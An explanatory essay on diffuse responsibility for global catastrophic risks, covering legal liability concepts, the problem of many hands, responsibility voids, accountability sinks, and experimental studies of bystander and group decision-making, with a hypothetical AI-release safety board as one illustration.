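# Diffuse responsibility for global catastrophic risks

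## What it means to answer for a disaster

Responsibility for a harm is diffuse when so many people and organisations have contributed to it that no court, employer or electorate can single one out. Small cases occur every day in committees and large firms, but the stakes are far higher with global catastrophic risks, which are possible events, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic from an engineered virus, that would do severe harm across the world. Such a disaster could leave an accountability gap, in which nobody can make any person or organisation explain the harm, pay compensation or give up a position.

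Researchers usually sort these risks by cause (an asteroid, a weapon, climate change) or by severity. A few have started to sort them by accountability instead. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such taxonomy, with six types of AI risk. The first is "diffusion of responsibility", and the others include wilful indifference and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

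### How bad is "catastrophic"?

There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a global catastrophic risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the term loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They exclude an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, include an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion, and deliberately leave the range in between vague.

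Other writers set a numerical threshold. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, as quoted by ScienceAlert, put it at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. With today's population, that is some eighty times the 10 million in the earlier example. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, set a higher threshold of a 25% loss of population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, and called the 10% level "global decimation risk". They admit that both figures are partly arbitrary, with 10% representing a loss that has historical precedents and 25% one that does not. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives no figure and refers to events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

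A common shorthand for a global catastrophe is an event that kills 10% of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani (2025) point out in their review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, that even the 1918 influenza pandemic killed only 5.4% of people then alive, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths. Covid-19, with about 7 million deaths and upper estimates near 20 million, falls much further short. The Black Death meets the threshold, but it happened in the fourteenth century and offers little evidence about modern courts or elections. Nearly all the evidence on accountability therefore comes from smaller disasters, and applying it to a global catastrophe requires extrapolation.

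The form a catastrophe must take is also in some dispute. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes a framework in which an existential catastrophe, the extreme case where humanity dies out or never recovers, requires one decisive event, several events at the same time, or a single chain of events. Many small independent events do not qualify. Chains matter for responsibility because a different person may control each link.

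### Four meanings of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for a disaster can mean that they caused it. It can also mean that they deserve blame, which usually requires that they knew of the danger (or had no excuse for not knowing) and could have acted otherwise. Lawyers tend to mean liability, which allows a court to order the person to pay or send them to prison. Responsibility can also mean a duty that comes with a post, as when an inspector is responsible for a bridge before anything has gone wrong. When a government gives a named official or department the job of preparing for a particular danger, that official or department is the risk owner.

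Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A careful driver who hits a child running out between parked cars causes the injury but does not deserve blame for it. A minister may resign over a failure in a department that she took over a month earlier. In most everyday accidents, though, such as a crash involving a lorry with bad brakes, the same party is responsible in all four senses.

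On 9 February 2015 the brakes of a 32-tonne tipper lorry failed on Lansdown Lane in Bath, England, and the lorry killed four people, including a four-year-old girl. It was eleven years old and had travelled 441,000 miles, according to The Construction Index's *Two jail for Bath tipper truck deaths*. The haulage firm had not carried out the recommended brake tests, according to SHP's *Two men convicted of manslaughter after four die in tipper truck incident*, and its mechanic had passed the vehicle as safe only weeks before the crash. A jury convicted the firm's owner and the mechanic of manslaughter by gross negligence, which is carelessness bad enough to count as a crime. The owner was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison.

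Every meaning of responsibility applies to that owner. His failure to maintain the lorry was a cause of the crash. He deserved blame, since the judge said that he and the mechanic had a cavalier attitude to maintaining vehicles, according to Albion Chambers' *Adam Vaitilingam QC and Sarah Regan successfully prosecute the owner and mechanic* (2017). He was held criminally liable. It was also his job to keep the firm's lorries fit for the road. The driver had the closest physical connection to the deaths, but the court cleared him of dangerous and careless driving. He had been with the firm for a few days and said he would never have driven the lorry had he known about the brakes, STV News' *Haulage boss and mechanic jailed over fatal crash in Bath* reported.

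The prison sentence came from a criminal case. But much of the argument about catastrophic risk concerns civil liability, the duty to pay for harm, and relies on a few legal terms. Variations on the lorry case illustrate most of these terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | An act without which the harm would not have happened; the usual legal test of causation | With sound brakes the lorry would have stopped, so the failure to repair them is a but-for cause of the crash |
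| Negligence | Liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care | A haulier skips brake tests that a careful haulier would carry out |
| Strict liability | Liability for harm whether or not the party took reasonable care | Under a strict rule, a firm that blasts rock with explosives pays for a neighbour's cracked wall, however careful it was |
| Vicarious liability | Liability of one party, usually an employer, for the wrongs of another acting on its behalf | The haulage firm pays for its mechanic's careless inspection |
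| Joint and several liability | Each liable party may have to pay the whole sum and must recover the others' shares itself | A haulier and a maker of faulty brake parts are both at fault; the victim collects everything from the maker, which then pursues the haulier |
| Judgment-proof | Having too few assets to pay the damages that a court could order | A firm that owns one old lorry faces a claim for millions |
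| Underdeterrence | Too little care, because the expected penalty is smaller than the expected harm | A haulier puts off a repair because few such crashes ever reach a court |
| Channelling | A rule that places all liability for an accident on one party named in advance | The operator of a nuclear reactor pays, even if a supplier's faulty valve started the accident |
| Shared residual liability | A proposed duty of all firms in an industry to cover the damages that the firm at fault cannot pay | Every other haulier would contribute to the unpaid part of the one-lorry firm's bill |

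### What sanctions are for

People hold someone answerable for a disaster by taking something away from them. Courts can make them pay damages or send them to prison, employers can end their careers by dismissing them, and voters can remove a government. Only damages compensate the victims. A conviction or a lost election is mainly a public judgement that someone behaved badly, which bereaved families often want as much as the money.

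Trials and inquiries also help other firms check for the same faults, because they compel people to produce documents and give evidence. At the Bath trial, a former driver of the same lorry described how the brake had once gone "straight to the floor" as he tried to stop behind a car, so any haulier who read his evidence knew to look for that fault.

Deterrence is different because it has to work before an accident happens. Suppose that a brake repair costs £2,000 and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash that would do £5 million of harm. The expected harm is £5,000, so the repair is worth making. An owner who would certainly have to pay for the crash has good reason to make it. But if the owner expects to be ordered to pay for only one such crash in five, the expected penalty drops to £1,000 and the repair no longer makes business sense. More generally, let *p* be the reduction in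 the chance of an accident, *H* the harm, *D* the penalty and *q* the chance that the penalty follows the harm. A precaution is worth its cost *c* to society when *c* is less than *pH*, but it is worth it to the owner only when *c* is less than *pqD*. Whenever *qD* is smaller than *H*, owners will skip some worthwhile precautions, which is called underdeterrence.

Holding people accountable for a catastrophe is useful mainly as a deterrent. No payment could compensate for the loss of a tenth of humanity, and, as Bostrom and Cirkovic observe, an existential disaster would leave no opportunity to learn from it. The prospect of a sanction might still change behaviour beforehand, but only if people believe that someone could impose it.

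### What a sanction needs

Each of these sanctions works only if four conditions hold together. The Bath case met all of them, but each one can fail in a global catastrophe.

1. **An identifiable party.** One small company ran the lorry. Hundreds of firms, laboratories and agencies may have had a part in a global catastrophe, which raises the problem of many hands: a group brings about an outcome, but no member alone meets the conditions for blame.
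2. **A provable link to the harm.** The prosecution could point to brake tests that the firm had skipped and to a driver who remembered earlier trouble. Where many contributions add up to a catastrophe, it might have happened without any particular one of them, and then none is a but-for cause.
3. **Something that the party can lose.** The owner had his liberty. No firm has assets on the scale of a worldwide disaster, so all of them are judgment-proof against it, and the officials who took the risk may have retired or died.
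4. **A body still able to impose the loss.** Bristol Crown Court convicted the two men 22 months after the crash. A catastrophe could leave no working court, or the party at fault could be a state that no court can compel.

A sanction requires an identifiable culprit, a proven causal link, and a culprit who can be made to answer for the harm, and catastrophes will differ in which of these is missing. If a virus escaped from a single laboratory and genetic evidence proved its origin, the culprit and the causal link would both be clear, but the laboratory could pay for only a minute fraction of the damage. The last condition was met after the Second World War, which counts as a global catastrophe on a looser definition, when the Allies tried surviving German leaders at Nuremberg. Those trials depended on the complete defeat of one side and a victor with its institutions intact, neither of which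 can be relied on.

A natural hazard may have no human cause, but people can still be responsible for it in the sense of holding a post. Bostrom and Cirkovic call earthquake risk "a joint venture between Nature and Man", since the damage depends so much on where and how people build. The people who write building codes and decide whether to enforce them hold such posts.

### Who had the duty?

Blame and liability come after a disaster, but someone may have had the job of preventing it. In a review commissioned by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani find it "almost impossible to state with certainty" who the duty-bearers for global catastrophic risks would be. They reason that these events have not happened yet, so there are no data to draw on. The only guide is smaller catastrophes, for which responsibility lies largely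 with states, which write the pandemic plans and look after the resilience of power grids.

The review shows how weak the duties are even where institutions exist. The International Health Regulations legally bind states, but neither the World Health Organization (WHO) nor anyone else has enforced the preparedness they call for. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO gave advice and handled much of the communication, but national and local governments managed the crisis, more or less independently of one another. According to the review, the WHO did not count as a duty-bearer. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no verification system. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, but the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence.

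"Almost impossible" is too strong a description for some hazards. For nuclear war, the review names the governments and militaries of nuclear-armed states as principally responsible. For asteroids, an international warning network has a defined trigger. When the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose above 1%, the network met, shared information with governments and organised more observations, which eventually ruled out the danger. "Almost impossible" fits newer technologies better, and the review singles out artificial intelligence as a notable gap.

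Sundaram and Mani's reason also does not fully support their conclusion. Without past cases, nobody can tell from practice who bears the duties, but a legislature can still name the duty-bearers in advance. Congress took a step in that direction in 2022. The U.S. Code now requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with designees of many other officials, including the Attorney General and the Administrator of NASA. The Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the law's passage and every ten years after that. These provisions create a duty to assess the risk and report on it, but not to prevent a disaster.

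## How organisations split decisions until no one is to blame

An organisation can have a clear duty to prevent a disaster and still fail even though none of its members has obviously failed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The common answers at the time were that whoever is at the top of the hierarchy is responsible for everything below, or that the whole group is responsible together. Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted of her own will, and then to test her excuses one by one.

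In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compares four candidates for blame in a complex organisation: the organisation as a person, its head, all the members together, and each member separately. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) quotes a passage in which Bovens worries that a complex organisation can turn a deliberate human act into "a sort of 'act of God'". The victims, like those of an earthquake, then have nobody to punish or claim compensation from.

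*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) used climate change as its example and proposed defining the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. A 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined this gap formally, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. The problem occurs when one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual member responsible for it.

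This claim is stronger than Thompson's. He described how hard it is to find the responsible people, whereas the formal definition requires that there are none. A critic can therefore deny that such cases exist either by finding a member who is responsible or by arguing that the group is not responsible.

A weaker version fits real disasters better. Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical literature, that in the standard cases some people are responsible for something. Observers are troubled because the blame those individuals deserve adds up to less than the harm seems to call for. In one such case, a Channel ferry sank on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy about checking and management, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault.

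### How division of labour provides excuses

A person is normally to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it, did something wrong, knew of the danger and were free to act otherwise. Dividing up the work can undermine all four conditions.

When people are interchangeable, it is doubtful whether any one of them caused the outcome. If a shipment needs two signatures and three managers sign, each can truthfully say that it would have left without her signature.

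Knowledge gets lost between departments. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crewman responsible for closing them was asleep, and the captain had no warning light on the bridge to show that they were open. Knowledge can be lost in a similar way when one company trains an AI model, another adapts it and a third sells the result.

People's freedom to act differently depends on their rank. A junior engineer may see the danger but have no authority to stop the work, while a director who has the authority may never have heard of it. The engineer could resign, but the company would probably fill the post within a month.

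Of the conditions for blame, wrongdoing is perhaps the easiest to remove by splitting up a decision. Suppose that twenty departments each build one part of a chemical plant, and company rules let each accept a 1% chance that its part will fail. If any one failure causes an accident, and the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Every department has met its standard, so if anyone did wrong, it was whoever set the standard without working out the total risk.

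These excuses are often weaker than they sound. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, returned to the problem using the example of the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. It is much easier to name the people who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well than to name one person who caused all the environmental damage, which may be impossible. Executives also cannot escape blame merely because they did not foresee which crew would ignore which procedure, since some kinds of carelessness are so common in large organisations that any competent manager should expect them.

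But Thompson concedes that after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm still exceeds the sum of the individual faults. This gap isn't obviously a flaw in the system of blame. People may expect a huge harm to be the work of someone equally guilty, when sometimes several ordinary mistakes are enough to cause it.

### A release that every member opposed

In real disasters it is hard to tell whether nobody is to blame or investigators have missed somebody, so philosophers often argue about an invented committee for which all the facts are known.

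Suppose a company wants to release an AI model and its safety board has three members, Ana, Ben and Carla. Company rules set three requirements: the model must be secure against theft, it must refuse to help anyone build a weapon, and staff must be able to shut it down. The board votes on each requirement separately, a majority decides, and the company releases the model if all three pass. Each member thinks a different requirement has failed.

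| | Secure against theft? | Refuses to help with weapons? | Can be shut down? | Own view of the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Board | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | **Released** |

A direct vote on the release would have gone 3–0 against it. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit used a similar case, in which an employee-owned firm votes on a pay cut to fund safety equipment, to argue that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is.

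Now suppose that thieves steal the model and do great harm with it. Ana seems blameless, because she correctly voted that the protection against theft was inadequate. Ben and Carla got that question wrong. If they had not read the security report, they would be to blame for carelessness and there would be no puzzle, so assume that the evidence was evenly balanced and that both judged it honestly.

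No member can escape blame by denying that they caused the release. The theft requirement passed by a single vote, so if Ben had voted no, it would have failed and the release would have stopped. The same is true of all six yes votes, two from each member, so each member's votes were a but-for cause of the release. Ignorance is also a weak defence, at least if the members discussed their views beforehand, since all three thought the release unsafe and could work out how the vote would go. Their remaining defence is that each of them answered three questions truthfully and could not have blocked the release without lying about at least one.

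Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees do not accept this defence. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they called claims that individual responsibility is missing in principle "too quick". On their account, an autonomous person is responsible for an outcome if she contributed to it causally and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. Ana, Ben and Carla could each have voted no on all three requirements. If such tactical voting is reasonable, all three are responsible for the release.

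The dispute with Pettit comes down to whether a board member may vote against her honest opinion on one question to get the overall decision she thinks is right. Braham and van Hees think she may. They say that if a moral rule forbids it, the rule creates the responsibility gap, and they call the result a normative void.

For a safety board, the honesty defence looks weak whichever side is right about tactical voting. Without lying, Ana could have told the others that she opposed the release, asked for a final vote on it, or taken her objection to the chief executive. She has a complete excuse only if the procedure also ruled out all these steps, and in that case whoever wrote the procedure bears much of the blame.

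### When nobody could have done more

If Braham and van Hees are right about the safety board, do any real voids remain? A unanimous vote does not create one. Suppose all three members had voted yes on every requirement. No single member could have changed the result, since each requirement would still have passed 2–1. But Braham and van Hees use a looser test of causation, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Ana's and Ben's votes were together enough to pass each requirement, and neither vote was enough alone, so both were causes. The same reasoning applies to Carla's votes, and since all three members could have voted no, all three are responsible.

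Duijf and Van De Putte found that voids occur in some committees even when members may vote however they like. By their definition, a void exists when a group reaches a decision that every member did everything she could to avoid. A member has done everything she could if no other vote would have been at least as good at avoiding the decision however her colleagues voted, and better for some combinations of their votes.

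Their example is a panel of three experts on a farming policy. The panel votes on whether the policy would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs one. The government adopts the policy only if the panel finds no inequality and its answers to the other two questions match. All three experts vote that the policy would cause no inequality and would produce a surplus, but that the country does not need one, so the government rejects it. An expert who voted "no surplus" instead would have helped the policy's chances if the majority saw no need for a surplus, but hurt them if the majority saw a need. Since each expert has to allow for every possible combination of her colleagues' votes, no other way of voting is reliably better, and by this definition none of the three is responsible for the rejection.

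The safety board cannot produce this kind of void, because a no vote there always counts against release. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that there are no voids where each answer always pushes the decision in the same direction. The proof is sound on its assumptions, but the farming example shows how strange those assumptions can be. If the three experts voted honestly, they all thought the policy should be rejected, and they got their way. Few people would say that none of them was responsible for the rejection. The definition leads to this result because it gives no weight to what members believe or want, and it treats them as having no idea how their colleagues will vote.

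In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees are less confident than before that voids are rare, and admit that their earlier reassurances about committees are not very convincing in other settings. In their example, two friends have agreed to meet but forgotten to say where. There are two equally likely places, each friend picks one, and they miss each other. Neither could have made this less likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible. The example is trivial, but similar failures of coordination can do serious harm.

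The same paper proves that designers of institutions must either allow a dictator, someone who can force any outcome regardless of what others do, or accept that some combination of choices will produce a void or fragmentation. Braham and van Hees use "fragmentation" for cases in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, a hiring committee might be tied between a male theorist, a female theorist and a male statistician, with the chair's casting vote going to the male theorist. The member who voted for the woman is then partly responsible for the appointment of a theorist but not of a man, while the member who voted for the statistician is partly responsible for the appointment of a man but not of a theorist.

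Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, and for catastrophic risks that seems right, since at least someone answers for each part of the decision. But fragmentation makes it hard for outsiders to assign blame, because every member can dispute how much her own part mattered. The theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices leads to fragmentation or a void. It doesn't show how often either occurs, and the feature that nobody is responsible for may not matter to anyone.

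### Blaming the organisation itself

Pettit and the political philosopher Christian List instead argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible. The safety board illustrates the first step of their argument. As a body it concluded that the model met every requirement, although none of its members believed that. Its view was therefore not simply the view of all or most of its members. An organisation behaves much like an agent if it forms such views by a settled procedure, keeps them consistent over time and acts on them.

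List and Pettit then ask whether such an agent can meet the usual conditions for responsibility. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and weigh the evidence about its options, and control which one it takes. They argue that a company with a safety board can meet these conditions through the people who work for it. Pettit also gives a practical reason to hold organisations responsible. If nobody does, he warns in a passage that Duijf and Van De Putte quote, "the door will open to abuses", since people could use organisations to do things that no one would have to answer for.

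*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, a reply to Pettit, grants for the sake of argument that corporations can bear moral responsibility but denies that anyone should assign it to them. It argues that doing so achieves nothing useful that other means cannot, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. The first point has some force. A court can order a company to pay damages under vicarious liability without deciding whether the company is morally guilty, and the damages will be the same. But damages alone are not a public judgement of wrongdoing, and where no individual did anything bad enough to deserve such a judgement, the company may be its only possible target.

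A more common worry is that blaming the company lets the people inside it escape. But a group's responsibility does not imply that its members are innocent, just as a getaway driver is no less guilty because the gang is guilty too. Thompson accepts that organisations should sometimes face legal and financial sanctions, and objects only to punishing no one else. If the organisation alone is responsible, then either all its members are equally to blame or all of them are excused, however differently they behaved. Members also bear much of the cost, since a fine on a company can fall on employees who had nothing to do with the decision. Whether prosecutors who can fine a company become less interested in pursuing its managers is a factual question that arguments about group agency cannot settle.

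### Is it only missing evidence?

A sceptic could say that this philosophy is unnecessary because someone is always to blame, and that investigators with every email and the minutes of every meeting would find out who.

The inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 gives the sceptic some support, because the gap in accountability was partly a political choice. Congress set up a commission of ten members from both parties, which published a 567-page report in 2004 and stated that its aim had not been "to assign individual blame". One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The report used phrases such as "information was not shared", and Thompson complains that readers cannot tell from them who failed to share it. The White House counterterrorism adviser, Richard Clarke, had accused Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser,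 and others of not taking the threat seriously. He also thought that the new administration had downgraded his office, which gave him less access to the president. A commission could have tried to establish whether Rice had neglected her duty or the trouble lay in how the White House was organised.

The safety board case is a problem for the sceptic. Everyone knows how each member voted and what each believed, yet philosophers still disagree about who is to blame. More evidence would not settle whether Ana should have voted tactically. Missing evidence therefore explains some gaps in responsibility but not others, and nobody seems to have counted how many real disasters fall into each group.

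Thompson's remedy does not depend on the answer. He would have an independent inquiry separate individual mistakes from structural defects, and then give named people the job of monitoring and correcting the structure. If the organisation fails again in the same way, it will be clear whom to blame. As he admits, this tackles the problem of many hands by adding more people, but each new person has a precisely defined task. They would be much like risk owners in government.

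### Beck and Davies on how institutions behave

The disputes about voids and group agency concern what responsibility means, which a survey of companies could not settle. Two other ideas, "organised irresponsibility" and "accountability sinks", are claims about how institutions behave, so evidence could disprove them.

In the 1980s the German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for a mismatch between modern hazards and older rules of proof. Courts, insurers and regulators developed their methods for accidents with a definite place, time and culprit. Pollution from many sources does not fit those methods, so institutions can acknowledge that the damage is real and still hold nobody liable for it. Beck's best-known example is the trial of a lead crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt for polluting the air. White dust was visible coming from its chimneys,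 and nobody denied the pollution. But three other glass factories nearby emitted the same substances, and the judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. Beck concluded that the more polluters there are, the safer each of them is from the law. This claim could be tested against conviction rates, but a single trial is weak evidence for it.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, coined the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that people hand a decision over to and that absorbs responsibility for it. People harmed by the decision can complain only to someone with no power to change it, and their complaints never reach anyone who has that power.

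In one of his cases, 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from Beijing in April 1999 without the right papers, and the Dutch agriculture ministry ordered the airline KLM to destroy them. Airline staff put them through a shredder. After a public outcry, KLM apologised but said the ministry's order had been unethical. The officials had left the killing to staff who had not chosen it.

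It would not have been hard to find people to blame for the squirrels' deaths. Somebody at the ministry signed the order, and somebody at KLM could have refused to switch on the machine. But the process never required anyone with the power to stop the killing to look at the animals and decide. Davies's accountability sinks therefore differ from the philosophers' responsibility voids, in which no member is to blame even after a full investigation. Whatever philosophers decide about voids, a company can reduce its sinks by giving front-line staff a way to stop a process and a manager who has to answer them.

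Davies also claims that responsibility for decisions has become more diffuse since the Second World War. The Schiphol case cannot support that claim. Supporting it would require comparing similar failures across several decades and counting how often someone in charge lost their job or was taken to court.

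## Why people take less responsibility when others share the decision

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame when many people cause a harm together. Economists and psychologists have studied a question that is easier to test, whether people behave worse because others share the decision. They often do. They may feel less responsible, or they may expect others to punish them less, and these two reasons are easy to confuse. Vicarious liability for employers addresses the expectation of less punishment but may not make people feel more responsible.

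### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose ten engineers notice the same crack in a dam. One report would be enough to get it repaired, but whoever reports it will annoy the management. Each engineer would rather report the crack than let the dam fail, but would prefer that a colleague report it. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of situation as a game.

Let *c* be the cost of acting and *a* the larger cost that each person bears if nobody acts. There are *n* people, none of whom knows what the others are doing, and each does nothing with the same probability *g*. A person who acts pays *c* for certain. A person who does nothing pays *a* only if the other *n* − 1 people also do nothing, so her expected cost is *a* × *g*ⁿ⁻¹. If acting were the cheaper option, everyone would act, and each would then do better to leave it to the rest. If doing nothing were cheaper, nobody would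 act, and each would then do better to step in. The probabilities settle only where the two costs are equal:

*c* = *a* × *g*ⁿ⁻¹, so *g* = (*c*/*a*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The chance that all *n* people do nothing is *g*ⁿ, or (*c*/*a*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). Game theorists call this solution the symmetric mixed equilibrium, because everyone chooses at random with the same probabilities and nobody can gain by changing only their own. If acting harms a person a fifth as much as general inaction would, so *c*/*a* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

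| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Extra people therefore make the dam slightly less safe, but the chance that nobody acts never rises above *c*/*a*, however large the group. If a disaster would harm each person a thousand times as much as preventing it would, the chance that nobody acts is at most one in a thousand. On this reasoning, people should hardly ever ignore a catastrophe that would kill them too.

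The reasoning fails when the danger is uncertain, because *a* is then an expected cost. Suppose that speaking up would cost an engineer £50,000 in lost promotion, and that she would pay £5 million to avoid the disaster. If she thinks the disaster has a 5% chance, *a* is £250,000 and *c*/*a* is 0.2 again. If she puts the chance below 1%, *a* is less than *c* and she keeps quiet even when nobody else knows about the crack.

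The obvious solution is for people to talk to each other, and Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the game to animals that must decide whether to warn of a predator. Florida scrub jays largely avoid the problem by taking turns as lookout, and a government does much the same when it appoints a risk owner.

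In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) showed that when people volunteer anonymously, larger groups fail to act more often than smaller ones, even if only one volunteer has to do the job. Sharing the burden among volunteers can work better. For example, if ten engineers sign the same report and management cannot punish them all, a large group may be more likely to act than a small one.

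### Bystanders to an emergency

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that at least 38 witnesses had watched without helping. Later investigations discredited that account, but it prompted Darley and Latané to run the experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They recruited 72 students for what they described as a discussion of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room, and the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help.

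The main comparison involved 52 women. Of the 13 who believed nobody else could hear the victim, 85% went for help before his voice cut out, about two minutes after he began to speak. So did 62% of the 26 who believed there was one other listener, and 31% of the 13 who believed there were four others.

The victim's chance of getting help changed much less. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of going for help, and they act independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, which is almost the same as with a single bystander. But help came more slowly from groups. After 45 seconds, about half of lone bystanders had gone for help, while Darley and Latané calculated that no one in a group of five would have done so yet. The experiment therefore supports the volunteer's dilemma's prediction that each person is less likely to act in a larger group, but not its prediction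 that larger groups fail more often.

Fischer and colleagues (2011) found in a meta-analysis that people are generally less likely to help when other bystanders are present, though the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied CCTV footage of public conflicts and found that someone usually helps. These findings are compatible because even if each person in a crowd is less likely to help, at least one of them may still do so.

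It is less clear why each person holds back. Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share the responsibility, that they share any later blame, and that each can assume somebody else has already gone for help. All three explanations predict less helping in larger groups, so the experiment could not distinguish between them. The students said the other listeners had not affected what they did. Those who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right.

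### When one refusal is not enough

One volunteer is enough to rescue a seizure victim or report a crack, but some harms are prevented only if everyone refuses to cause them. For example, if eight laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, all eight would have to decline. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment on this kind of decision using real mice. The experimenters offered each of 124 people, mostly students, €10 to let them gas one healthy mouse. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10, and a single agreement was enough to kill all eight mice.

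A significantly larger share of people chose the money in groups than alone, and every mouse in the group condition died. People who thought the other seven would probably all refuse were less willing to kill.

Nobody could punish the participants, so fear of punishment cannot explain the difference. But it isn't clear that they felt less responsible, since refusing in a group may achieve less. Suppose that each of the other seven has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, so one more refusal saves an average of 0.06 mice. If each has a 90% chance, one more refusal saves an average of 3.8 mice. Below about 74%, a person who cares only about the expected number of mice saved has less reason to refuse in the group than when deciding alone about one mouse.

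Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a children's cancer charity. People who made the choice repeatedly in groups became more selfish, while those deciding alone did not, on average. When group members chose one after another, almost nobody gave to the charity after learning that someone before them had taken the money.

Outside the laboratory, people also argue that someone else would take their place if they refused. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, defended arms exports to Saudi Arabia by telling Parliament that other Western countries would quickly replace Britain as the supplier. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, the company would have "just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". This excuse is weakest when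 everyone relies on it, because each person's belief that the others will go ahead then helps make that belief true.

### Handing the decision to someone else

A person who wants to avoid blame can also let somebody else decide. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how well this works. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, with each point worth three Swiss francs. Player A could split the points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and player B and 1 each for the other two players, the recipients. A could also pass the choice to B, who then had to make it. One recipient, picked at random, could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

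In the main version, with 144 participants, recipients mostly punished whoever made the final choice. In another version, A could pass the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

| Source of the unfair split | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it directly | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
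| A delegated and the die picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring each player's responsibility by their share of the rise in the probability of the bad outcome. Based on how people played, the chance of an unfair split was 39% at the start and 40% after A delegated the choice to B. B's choice then raised it to 100%. A was therefore responsible for 1 of the 61 percentage points, or about 2%. Recipients blamed A more than that, taking about a quarter of the points they deducted from the two players from A, perhaps because A could have chosen the fair split. The measure still predicted punishment better than rival measures based on inequality or the players' intentions.

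The same experiment helps to separate fear of punishment from a wish to feel less responsible. When recipients could not punish anyone, 17% of A players delegated. They had no financial reason to, because B might choose the fair split, so some of them may have wanted to feel less responsible. When recipients could punish, 56% delegated. Delegating then had the highest expected earnings, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Over ten rounds with changing partners, recipients never learned to punish A more, and A players delegated more often in the later rounds.

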